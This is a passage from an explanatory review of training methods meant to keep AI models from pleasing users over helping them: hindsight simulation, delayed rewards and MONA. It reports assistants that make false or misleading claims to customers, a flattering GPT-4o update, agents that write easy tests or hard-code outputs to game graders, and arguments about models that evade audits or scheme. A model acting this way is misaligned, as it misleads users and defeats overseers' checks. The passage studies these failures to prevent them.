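| 10 | 3.1 | 7–97% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 36–83% |
| 40 | 0.13 | 59–65% |

With γ = 0.9, two assistants can differ by at most 10 in total, so an error of 9 means the ratings might carry almost no information about the long run. After 20 steps the evaluator could still prefer the worse outcome more often than not, but after 40 steps the error is small.

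The theorem doesn't prove that hindsight protects the evaluator from influence, because it assumes an evaluator who adds up past benefits correctly whatever the assistant has told them. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary human feedback as the case N = 0. In the theorem, this case describes an evaluator who ignores the future, but the customer with the television had a false belief about it. The argument against manipulation depends on keeping the conversation out of the world model, and the bound doesn't measure how well that works.

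A real evaluator also remembers the conversation when giving the rating, so charm or flattery might still raise the score. The assistant might also change how the user interprets the outcome, for instance by convincing them that 20 minutes of battery life is plenty. Hindsight replaces the evaluator's prediction with a simulated result, which the evaluator still has to judge.

The bound also doesn't cover errors in the simulation. If each simulated benefit could be off by 0.05 in either direction and γ = 0.9, the comparison between two assistants could be wrong by a further 0.89 after 20 steps or 0.99 after 40. Simulating more steps reduces the error from stopping early but allows more error from the world model.

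### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and report that it did substantially better than immediate feedback in all three. The shopping task covers ten types of product, including televisions, laptops and refrigerators. Each product has a price and eight features that can be present, absent or unspecified, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible combinations of features per type. The restaurant task has the same structure, with ten cuisines and features such as fresh pasta or live entertainment. The course task has ten subjects, with features such as certification and the instructor's background.

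The assistant usually knows the features, while the customer has to ask about them. In some scenarios the customer can see the prices, and in others the assistant has to provide those too. The shopping experiments measured *true utility* as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- 1 if the product has the feature and the customer has no preference about price
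- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product has the feature and the customer wants the cheapest

The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same family, played the customer, made the purchases and gave the ratings. Each assistant had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. The test set had 1,200 scenarios.

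Liang and colleagues used two standard training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores that a reward model gives the assistant's responses, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the assistant directly to the comparisons.

They also compared two amounts of hindsight. With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns only some of the facts, such as whether the product they bought has the required feature. With *oracle hindsight*, they learn all of them. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

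| Feedback in training | Rating, PPO | True utility, PPO | Rating, DPO | True utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. Customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. A developer choosing among the three PPO assistants by their ratings would have picked this one.

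Partial hindsight raised utility under PPO from −0.71 to 0.18. The best possible score is 0 in scenarios with no suitable product, so the gap between 0.18 and 1 isn't a useful measure of failure. Oracle hindsight added only another 0.05 or 0.06, so most of the benefit came from partial hindsight.

With immediate feedback, PPO also did more damage than DPO, a statistically significant difference. This is consistent with overoptimisation. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new replies and reinforcing those that the reward model scores highly, so it has more opportunities to find replies that please users without helping them.

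In another experiment, the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes in place of Llama-3.1-70B. Its simulations were less accurate, but true utility under PPO still reached 0.12. This is the best evidence that the world model doesn't have to be more capable than the assistant, at least when the outcomes are this simple.

The experiments don't separate the effect of seeing an outcome from the effect of having more information. A customer who learns after buying a television that it lacks 8K could have used that fact just as well before buying. If evaluators had checked each reply against the product list, training might have produced an equally honest assistant without simulation. Hindsight would have a clearer advantage where nobody has such a list, or where the harm comes from what the user does with accurate information.

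Partial hindsight also left a loophole. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight presented A as the only suitable option and gave no details of the others, so the customer bought A. The utility of this purchase was 770 / 950 = 0.81 instead of 1, but a customer who learns only about the dishwasher they bought can't discover the loss. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which might still encourage assistants to conceal prices. It could also fail to expose an assistant that talks people out of good purchases.

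### How immediate feedback changed the assistants' claims

Ratings and utility show that customers were making bad purchases, but not what the assistants did to cause them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by a partly overlapping team, examined the models trained on immediate feedback. They took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each. The cheapest product either had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed for it. Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present in these shares of cases:

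| Information given to the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant usually claimed that the feature was present, even when the product information showed that it was absent. It was most likely to mislead when it had no information. This is direct evidence that training on immediate ratings can produce unfounded optimism.

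The follow-up also tested whether the assistant had lost track of the facts. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities of its answers as estimates of its beliefs. They then calculated

index = 1 − |correlation between beliefs and claims|.

An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the beliefs, while an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than much more confused about it. Probabilities on multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of a model's beliefs, but this result makes simple forgetting a less likely explanation.

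*Paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression, also became more common. For example, a reply might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Before training, paltering was associated with a 0.49 drop in customer utility, after accounting for other kinds of misleading language. After training, the drop was 0.89, while the drop for unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. These figures are approximate because an AI judge labelled the replies, and people given similar labelling tasks often disagreed.

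Paltering is a good reason to check outcomes as well as facts. Each sentence about the fund could pass a fact-check, but an evaluator who saw the investor lose money would have reason to mark the advice down. A single outcome can still mislead, since risky funds often do well, so the evaluator would need to see many simulated outcomes, or one typical of the risk.

### The study with 200 people

In training, a language model simulated every customer. Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants with 200 people recruited online. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the first assistant and ten used the second.

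Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature or the price. The assistants' answers had been generated in advance. Participants then decided whether to buy a product and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, while the others learned nothing new. Everyone then rated the assistant again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

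| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first assistant gave false information in 80% of the scenarios and the second in none. Participants nevertheless rated the two almost equally until they learned the outcome. People who gave the hindsight-trained assistant higher initial ratings also tended to get better results, but initial ratings of the other assistant were not significantly related to results.

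These results are strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to detect bad advice, but weaker evidence that people reward it. The misleading assistant's initial lead was only 0.05 points, and with 100 people in each group, the real difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 points in its favour to 0.2 against it. The gap between the assistants' ratings was much larger with simulated customers. If people are almost indifferent between the two assistants, training on their immediate ratings would do little to discourage false claims, but it might not encourage them as quickly as the simulations suggest.

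The ten people who used the same assistant in the same scenario drew on the same prepared answers. The study therefore shows clearly how people respond to ten sets of answers from each assistant, but less clearly how the assistants would perform in other conversations. The participants also had nothing at stake, since they were shopping with imaginary money to meet requirements they had been given.

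The researchers compared Llama-3.1-70B's choices and ratings with those of people in a separate study. This helps check the training data, but agreement on typical conversations wouldn't guarantee agreement on the unusual ones that training might produce.

### Truthfulness outside the training task

An assistant that learns to exaggerate about televisions might also become less truthful about other things. Liang and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA, in which a model chooses between a true and a false answer to questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Models trained on immediate shopping feedback did worse than before training, while models trained on hindsight feedback did better. Neither group was trained on any other new data.

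HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up information in a text. Llama-3-8B's accuracy was:

| | Answers to questions | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shopping training | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| After immediate feedback | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| After hindsight feedback | 58% | 62% | 60% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so immediate feedback removed nearly all of the model's modest ability on two of the three tests. Hindsight feedback improved on the original model by only 1 to 4 points. The results are stronger evidence that the harm from immediate feedback spreads to other tasks than that hindsight feedback makes models more truthful in general.

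A test of whether models judge uses of personal information appropriately, scored as a correlation, showed a similar pattern. The original model scored 0.615, compared with 0.603 after immediate feedback and 0.664 after hindsight feedback. GPT-4 scored 0.634. These tests measure how well a model classifies statements or picks answers. *Machine Bullshit* found a gap between models' beliefs and their claims, so a better score doesn't guarantee that the model will be more honest with users.

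### Larger models and harder outcomes

The assistants in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the ones in use in late 2026. Liang and colleagues expect the method to get better as AI improves, because better world models will simulate outcomes more realistically. This seems plausible for the average quality of feedback. But a more capable assistant will also be better at finding cases where the world model is wrong, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

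If the assistant's own model is also the simulator, its mistakes carry over into the simulation. A model that has wrongly learned that a herb cures migraines may recommend the herb and then simulate a patient who recovers. Keeping the conversation out of the simulation doesn't help, because the mistake was there before the conversation began. Simulated hindsight can remove the reward for persuading people of things that are false according to the model, but correcting the model's mistakes requires outside evidence.

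*Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that developers now often add synthetic training data based on written rules for the model's behaviour. Human feedback is still central, however, and most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more likely to appease users than to give them accurate, constructive advice.

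Evidence from actual use supports part of this account. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated a language model's answers, then reconsidered the ratings after acting on the answers. They often revised them, especially for accuracy and relevance. The paper suggests that immediate ratings may overestimate a model's performance because fluency and coherence are easier to notice at first than usefulness.

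Other evidence makes the shopping results look like an extreme case. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that consulting an AI model improved people's accuracy on average in tasks with a correct answer. Making the model more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with and flatter users) changed how much it influenced their choices, but the study found little sign that users' preferences or market forces were pushing models towards more harmful sycophancy. The effects could be worse in areas closer to people's identity, such as politics, according to the paper.

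*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an assistant. The one instructed to be objective was much better at standing by correct answers under pressure, but participants gave it lower scores for respect and satisfaction than they gave the other three. The two versions designed to be sycophantic scored no higher than the ordinary assistant, which was already fairly sycophantic. Immediate ratings would therefore have counted against the most reliable version. It is less clear that hindsight would have helped. Seeing an outcome can correct a rating only if better advice leads to a visibly better outcome, and the quality of the participants' final writing did not differ significantly between versions.

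Most personal advice is harder to evaluate than a television's resolution. *Position* (2026), which calls on developers to offer a mode optimised for users' long-term well-being, proposes rewarding results such as less regret and sustained progress towards a person's goals. An assistant could influence these results too. It might reduce regret by helping someone make a better decision, or by persuading them afterwards that a bad one was fine. A simulation would have to distinguish between these cases, and a model of how a typical person feels may not be enough. Liang and colleagues suggest adapting simulations to each user's preferences, expertise and tolerance for risk, but leave this to future work.

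In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues go further and propose simulating how a model's advice could spread through society in areas such as public policy and healthcare. They also provide 100 scenarios that test whether models can foresee indirect harm from requests that seem harmless. At this scale, the world model would have to predict how large numbers of people would respond to the advice and to one another, and there would be no product list to check the result against.

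## Waiting for real outcomes before giving the reward

A simulated outcome is only as accurate as the model that predicts it. Developers can avoid that problem by letting people act on the AI's advice and giving the reward only once the real results are known. OpenAI promised a step in this direction in 2025, after an update made ChatGPT so eager to please that the company withdrew the update within days.

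### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that ChatGPT told a user who had jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal that the plan had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later, on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

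OpenAI explains its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

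Changing the weights of the reward signals can make training reinforce a reply it would otherwise discourage. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering reply −1 and the users' ratings give it +2. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the reply scores −0.7 and training discourages it, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores +0.2 and training reinforces it.

The checks before release missed the problem. Standard tests gave good results, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to some users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users.

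In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Waiting longer might not have been enough, though. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to the new version each day, and return visits take longer to measure than a thumbs-up.

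Return visits are also an unclear sign of usefulness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. In either case, a developer who rewards a model for frequent visits can't assume that the visitors are better off.

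OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It did not describe the new measures or give results, and it still counted daily, weekly and monthly return visits as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

Some people continued to like GPT-4o. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model, which 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used every day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people and reported that users were protesting, partly because they found the newer model cold. These users are a small, self-selected group, and the version they were defending was not the one OpenAI had already withdrawn. Still, time alone evidently doesn't turn everyone against an agreeable model, so a delayed grade has to measure something other than whether the user is still pleased.

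### Paying now and revising later

*Without specific countermeasures*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes a hypothetical company that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of work. When Alex gives business advice, its reward depends partly on how promising the advice sounds and partly on how well it works when people follow it. The simplest way to include real results in the reward is to wait for them. If Alex recommends a price rise, the evaluator could look at a month of sales before giving any reward.

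A developer who doesn't want to wait could give a provisional reward at once and revise it as information arrives. Suppose the evaluator gives the advice to raise the price a reward of 0.8 on the first day, then changes it to −0.5 a month later, when sales have fallen. Training has already made the advice more likely, in proportion to the 0.8. To replace the first reward with the final one, the developer has to apply a correction in proportion to the difference between them, −1.3.

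A later correction to the reward may be too small because the policy has changed in the meantime. For example, if a single weight sets the log-odds of recommending a price rise, each update for that recommendation is the reward times (1 − the probability of the recommendation), ignoring the step size. If the probability starts at 50%, a provisional reward of 0.8 moves the weight by 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.40. If a month of further training raises the probability to 90%, correcting the reward to −0.5 moves the weight by only −1.3 × 0.1 = −0.13. The two updates together raise the weight by 0.27, whereas the correct reward on the first day would have lowered it by 0.25.

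The developer could save the original calculation and apply a correction of −1.3 × 0.5 = −0.65, which gives exactly the right total in this example. But in a large network, a step calculated for last month's weights may have a different effect on this month's. The developer could also go back to a saved copy of the model and repeat the month's training with the final grades, which would double the computation.

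### Fewer rounds and older policies

Waiting also limits how often a developer can try a policy, see the results and improve it. A one-hour wait allows 8,760 rounds in a year, and a one-month wait allows 12. More users make each round more informative but don't add rounds. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a company that wants a model to maximise the company's profit over the next year. Carlsmith writes that training the model on many year-long attempts is a poor strategy because there isn't enough time.

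The rounds can overlap, so the developer could update the model every day using grades for the advice it gave 30 days earlier. But those grades are for a policy that is 30 updates old. Training on them may correct mistakes that the current policy no longer makes, and they contain no information about tricks it has learned since. If a harmful trick first appears on day 10, the developer won't have a grade that exposes it until day 40. With provisional rewards, training could reinforce the trick throughout those 30 days.

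### Finding the action that mattered

A grade given a month after a reply also reflects everything else that happened during the month. Suppose one reply changes a user's satisfaction by 0.01 points on a ten-point scale, and satisfaction varies between users with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer comparing users who received the reply with users who didn't would need about 640,000 users in total for the effect to be twice its standard error. ChatGPT has enough users to make some comparisons of this kind, but not to make one for every reply.

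*Credit assignment* means working out which actions deserve credit for a later reward. The usual method, actor-critic training, uses a second network, the critic, to predict the rewards still to come. When events turn out better than the critic predicted, training gives most of the credit to recent actions. If the credit shrinks by 20% with each step back in time, an action 35 steps earlier directly receives only 0.8³⁵, or 0.04%, of the full amount. The critic can learn to predict the distant reward and so carry the information back to earlier actions, but this is hard when many random rewards come in between.

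*Hindsight credit assignment* instead trains a model to estimate which action the agent probably took, given a reward that came later. (The word "hindsight" here refers to dividing up credit, not to what an evaluator sees before grading.) The credit that a later reward gives to an action is

reward × (probability of the action, given that reward) / (probability of the action under the policy).

For example, suppose an agent takes an umbrella on half of all mornings, but had taken it on 80% of the days when it stayed dry in a shower. The reward for staying dry is then multiplied by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 when crediting the choice to take the umbrella, and by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 when crediting the choice to leave it. A compliment at lunch is equally likely with or without the umbrella, so its reward is multiplied by 1 for both choices. Equal credit for every action has no effect on the policy because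 the probabilities must add up to 1, which is also why the corruption cancels in decoupled approval.

*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this method and measures when it helps. In a small test with two actions and very noisy rewards, the variance of the updates was 5.99 with an ordinary policy gradient and 0.11 with a perfect hindsight model. Most of the other tests used hindsight models that had to learn during training.

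One of these was a 50-step version of the umbrella problem. Only the first action matters, and it determines whether the final reward is −0.02 or +0.02. Every earlier step gives a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12. The sum of these random rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so detecting the right action with any confidence by comparing total rewards would take roughly 4,900 episodes. The new method learned faster than every alternative in the comparison, including three actor-critic versions.

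A second test varied delay and noise separately. An agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit, which takes 39 steps to land, and gets +1 for a catch or −1 for a miss. The paddle locks after a set number of steps, and the agent receives random rewards in the meantime. When the paddle locked after four steps and the random rewards were ±1.5, actor-critic training failed almost completely, while the hindsight method did well. When the paddle stayed free until the end, actor-critic training became competitive. With random rewards of only ±0.5, it was the best method at nearly every delay. Long delays therefore did the most damage when large random rewards came between the action and the result.

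The hindsight method did much worse than actor-critic training at landing a simulated spacecraft, a task where rewards come quickly but depend on speed, tilt and contact with the ground. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the hindsight model failed to link each reward to the action that caused it.

Personal advice probably combines both difficulties. A month of someone's life is long and noisy, which favours hindsight methods, but its outcome has many causes, as in the landing task. The hindsight model also has to match the current policy, so developers usually train it only on recent data. If outcomes take a month to arrive, recent data won't include them yet. These experiments used small simulated worlds that didn't involve giving advice, so they are better evidence of which problems to expect in a chatbot than of how large those problems would be.

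### Predicting the slow outcome from a fast one

Companies that run A/B tests face the same wait, since it can take months to see whether a change helps keep customers. They often use a *surrogate metric*, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. A *surrogate index* combines several of these. For example, it might weight a customer's visits and viewing time in the first two weeks by how well each predicted whether past customers stayed.

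This works only if the quick measurements capture everything about the change that affects the long-term outcome. Suppose a video service starts the next episode automatically, which increases viewing for two weeks but annoys people enough that they cancel in the third month. The extra viewing will raise the index, because in the past extra viewing came from people who were enjoying themselves.

The largest field evidence here comes from Netflix. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) describes a 2023 evaluation of 200 A/B tests covering 1,098 versions of the service. Predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with the results after 63 days in 95% of cases. For launch decisions, the predictions had a precision of 79%, so about one in five of the launches they supported did not hold up on the longer-term results. Using the predictions saves seven weeks per test, which is useful if a wrong launch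 is easy to reverse.

Amudala also looked for surrogates that mislead about particular groups of users. For example, more viewing might predict loyalty among new users but fatigue among heavy ones. Amudala used public data to build 50 simulated A/B tests from advertising and 30 from a short-video service. The best early measurements pointed the opposite way from the overall long-term result in 68% of the user-group comparisons in the video tests and 13% in the advertising tests. Because the method compares each group's early result with the long-term result for all users, not with that group's own, a high figure suggests that groups differ but doesn't prove that any were harmed.

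Amudala reports that launch decisions based on the best surrogates agreed with the long-term outcome about 98% of the time. But the surrogates recommended launching all 80 changes, and 79 of them were beneficial in the long term, so a company that launched everything without measuring anything would have done equally well. The simulations therefore can't show whether the surrogates would catch a harmful change.

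Even the Netflix figures apply only to choosing among changes that engineers had already designed. A surrogate used to train a model could be overoptimised like any other proxy, and so could a provisional reward, which is a guess at the final grade. Neither study trained a model on the slow outcome itself, so they don't show how much a recommender system or chatbot would improve if a company did.

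### Evaluators who have changed their minds

If people grade a model's action a month later, they may have spent that month talking to the model, which could influence their grade. The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that this makes it unsafe to choose actions by how people rate them in hindsight. Its example is an advertisement that makes viewers obsessed with paperclips. Someone who considers the likely result beforehand will reject the advertisement, but the people it has affected will be delighted with the result and grade it highly.

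Better information does not solve this problem. In the paperclip case, the evaluators could know every fact about what happened and still approve, because the advertisement changed what they want. The report is mainly about getting a model to reveal facts that it knows and people don't, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. For this problem, it instead proposes learning the effects of actions from experience, but having people judge the predicted results before anyone acts.

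Judging in advance can bring back the same problem if the predicted future is hard to understand. Evaluators might judge an unfamiliar society by whether its inhabitants seem happy, which again favours whatever made them happy, including manipulation. The report suggests asking people in the near future to judge between possible later futures other than the one they are living in. People today could approve next year's judges, who would approve the judges for the year after. Each step requires looking only a short way ahead, though an early mistake could affect every later step.

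This objection is strongest when the model can affect what people value, and much weaker when its advice can be proved wrong regardless of what anyone wants. A traveller who misses a connection because of bad advice about transfer times knows the advice was bad, however pleasant the conversation was. For this kind of advice, a delayed grade is clearly better than an immediate one.

Developers could also have the model graded by someone other than the people it talks to. The *Appendices* to Cotra's essay consider a model that talks to people who believe the Earth is flat while better-informed people grade its honesty. This would discourage the model from telling flat-Earth believers what they want to hear. But the model could instead learn to cater to the mistaken beliefs of even the best-informed evaluators available. Cotra compares this to the medieval Catholic Church training a model with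 its best scholars as graders.

Cotra makes a similar argument about revising rewards after discovering bad behaviour. A model that is trying to maximise its reward would start aiming for the reward that stands after revisions. It would avoid a trick when people might find out later, and use it when they probably wouldn't. Suppose a trick earns a reward of 1 and audits catch 5% of cases. The revised reward for a caught case would have to be below −19 to make the trick's average reward negative. Even then, the model could still gain reward by learning to recognise the cases that audits miss and using the trick only in those.

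This argument assumes that the model is capable and understands how people record and revise its rewards. Cotra supports the argument with a thought experiment, not a test. Revision still removes the reward for every trick that people eventually discover, unlike immediate grading. It protects developers most when they are likely to discover the trick before training makes it common.

### Longer delays and longer-term goals

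A model rewarded for results a month away has reason to plan a month ahead. Carlsmith asks whether it might also acquire goals that extend beyond the training *episode*, the period in which outcomes can affect its rewards. Such goals could lead a model to behave well in training only so that it could pursue them later, which Carlsmith calls scheming.

Longer episodes do not directly reward goals about what happens after the episode ends. If training counts one month of consequences, it will penalise a model for ignoring those consequences, but not for ignoring what happens in a trillion years. It will also penalise a model that openly sacrifices reward during that month for something later. The same reasoning applies to five-minute and year-long episodes.

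Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets more practice at predicting and reasoning about distant consequences, which could help long-term goals develop. Carlsmith also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future, but doesn't see how to justify it. Even a model that wants only this month's reward could support an attempt to take control of the reward process, if the attempt would bring it more reward within the month.

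Revisable rewards make it harder to limit the length of an episode. A task might take an hour, but if people can revise its reward up to two years later, its consequences over those two years can affect the reward. Developers could set a deadline for revisions, but a model with access to the deadline could time a deception to last until then.

Developers could also keep the optimisation horizon short by waiting a month to grade a reply and then reinforcing only that reply. But later replies can still affect the grade if the user keeps talking to the same assistant. Suppose the assistant recommends a bad investment on day 1, persuades the user on day 20 that the losses are normal, and gets a good grade for the recommendation on day 30. Training then reinforces the recommendation partly because of the later persuasion. Short horizons are meant to prevent this kind of multi-step reward hacking.

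The alternative to waiting is to reward short-term behaviour according to the long-term results that evaluators expect from it. Carlsmith thinks this could also give a model long-term goals, and in one respect it may be riskier. An evaluator might predict that a model's plan will make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do serious harm to other people. Training would then give the same reward to a model that cares about avoiding the harm and one that doesn't, whereas a reward based on the actual results after three years could distinguish between them.

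## Approval given in advance with short-horizon optimisation

If a reward arrives after a month, an agent has an incentive to spend that month improving its grade. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) removes this incentive. An evaluator rates each action by how useful they expect it to be in the future, without waiting for the outcome. Training then reinforces the action based only on this rating and any immediate reward. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind released *MONA* in January 2025 and published it at a machine learning conference that July. The idea comes from Christiano's approval-directed agents. The DeepMind researchers turned it into a training method and tested it on language models.

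### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action lets a later action earn an undeserved reward. For example, an agent might cover a camera and then do something the camera would have caught. MONA does not target *single-step reward hacking*, in which one action earns an undeserved reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters its user to get a high rating.

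*MONA* argues that this is still progress, because a single action gives an agent fewer ways to mislead its evaluator and usually does less damage. A long plan can also lead to situations people have never seen, where the evaluator may have little to go on except the score. In Filan's (2025) interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the *MONA* researchers, expected multi-step hacking to be more severe in future systems and much harder to fix. These claims are judgements rather than measurements, and their soundness depends on what counts as one step.

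### What each method reinforces

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it:

ordinary credit = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

MONA replaces everything after the first term with the evaluator's approval:

MONA credit = r₀ + approval₀

In a variant of the earlier example, the agent loses 0.1 points on the step where it gets permission to write to its evaluator's log, then collects an undeserved 10 points three steps later. With γ = 0.9, ordinary training gives the step a credit of −0.1 + 7.29 = 7.19. With MONA, the credit is −0.1 plus the evaluator's approval. An evaluator who sees no use for the permission might give that step 0 and give 0.5 to a step that visibly helps with the task, in which case training favours the helpful step.

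The evaluator in this example only needs to judge the preparation less useful than honest work, and can do so without suspecting a hack. The preparation will often look less useful, because the first step of a hack tends to seem odd to someone who doesn't know its purpose. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the evaluator can see the point of each step.

Rating every step does not give this protection if the agent is still trained to maximise the sum of the rewards, because an early step then gets credit for what it makes possible later. Many developers now train agents this way. MONA cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval, and runs an ordinary policy gradient update. Unlike decoupled approval, it rates the action the agent carries out, so an action that immediately corrupts its own rating can still be rewarded.

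### Which later events the agent has an incentive to control

*MONA* states the difference as a theorem about *causal influence diagrams*, which use arrows to show what affects what. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Each state affects a reward, and all of these rewards count towards the agent's objective. The agent therefore has a control incentive over every state and reward from the current step onwards. With MONA, only the current reward and the current approval count towards the objective. The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect the objective, so the agent has a control incentive only over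 the current step's state, reward and approval.

The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to make its current action look good. It also describes incentives, not behaviour, so an agent might still take the first step of a hack for some unrelated reason and then find that the remaining step is rewarded immediately. The researchers say they therefore can't prove that MONA rules out any class of reward hacks, though they consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks. The diagram also assumes that approval does not depend on what happens later, and if it does, the missing arrows have to be added back.

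### Writing tests and then passing them

The first experiment models a developer who can't reliably check an agent's work and asks the agent to help. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests for it. It then writes a program, which the system scores on the same tests. A fixed copy of the model grades the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention whether the tests cover the whole problem.

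An agent can exploit this by writing tests that are correct but too easy. If the problem is to count certain items in a list, the agent can test only lists for which the answer is 0 and submit a program that always returns 0.

The scoring makes this attractive. The tests' grade has a tenth of the weight of the program's grade, and the program loses 0.002 points per character. Suppose that thorough tests score 0.9 and require a program of 350 characters, while easy tests score 0.8 and require 100 characters. If both programs pass their own tests, the easy tests earn 0.01 points less than the thorough ones in the first step and 0.5 more in the second. Ordinary training therefore favours the easy tests by 0.49 points, whereas MONA disfavours them by 0.01 because it doesn't count the second step when it reinforces the first.

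The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times. Agents given ordinary training wrote easy tests and programs that passed them, so they earned a high observed reward but scored poorly on hidden tests. Agents trained with MONA earned less observed reward but did better on the hidden tests. Both kinds of agent had tried the trick during training, so MONA's advantage did not come from a failure to discover it.

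Filan asked why MONA should discourage easy tests, since they can be correct. Lindner answered that the grading model probably favours thorough tests slightly, without being told to. If the grader looked only at correctness, training would favour neither kind, and the outcome would depend on what the model tended to write before training. The researchers did not test this. Lindner defended the grader as a fair stand-in for a person who can't judge tests well but finds a set of near-identical ones strange. This seems reasonable, but it means that MONA removed the reward for easy tests, while the preference for good ones would have come from the grader.

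Some agents also found a single-step hack. They wrote a program with a separate rule for each test input, which returned the expected output without solving the problem. MONA does not prevent this, because the entire hack takes place in the second step. The penalty for long programs removed any gain in reward from it. Another limitation is that Gemini was already too good at these problems to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

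### Loan decisions and a hidden signal

In the second experiment, the agent reads an invented loan application and summarises the relevant facts. It then accepts or rejects the application from that summary alone. The developers don't want the agent to use the applicant's nationality, so a second model reads each summary and penalises any mention of nationality, even an indirect one.

The researchers built the data to make cheating worthwhile. Checking whether an applicant's income exceeds their expenses gives the correct decision in 70% of cases, while checking nationality gives it in all of them. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

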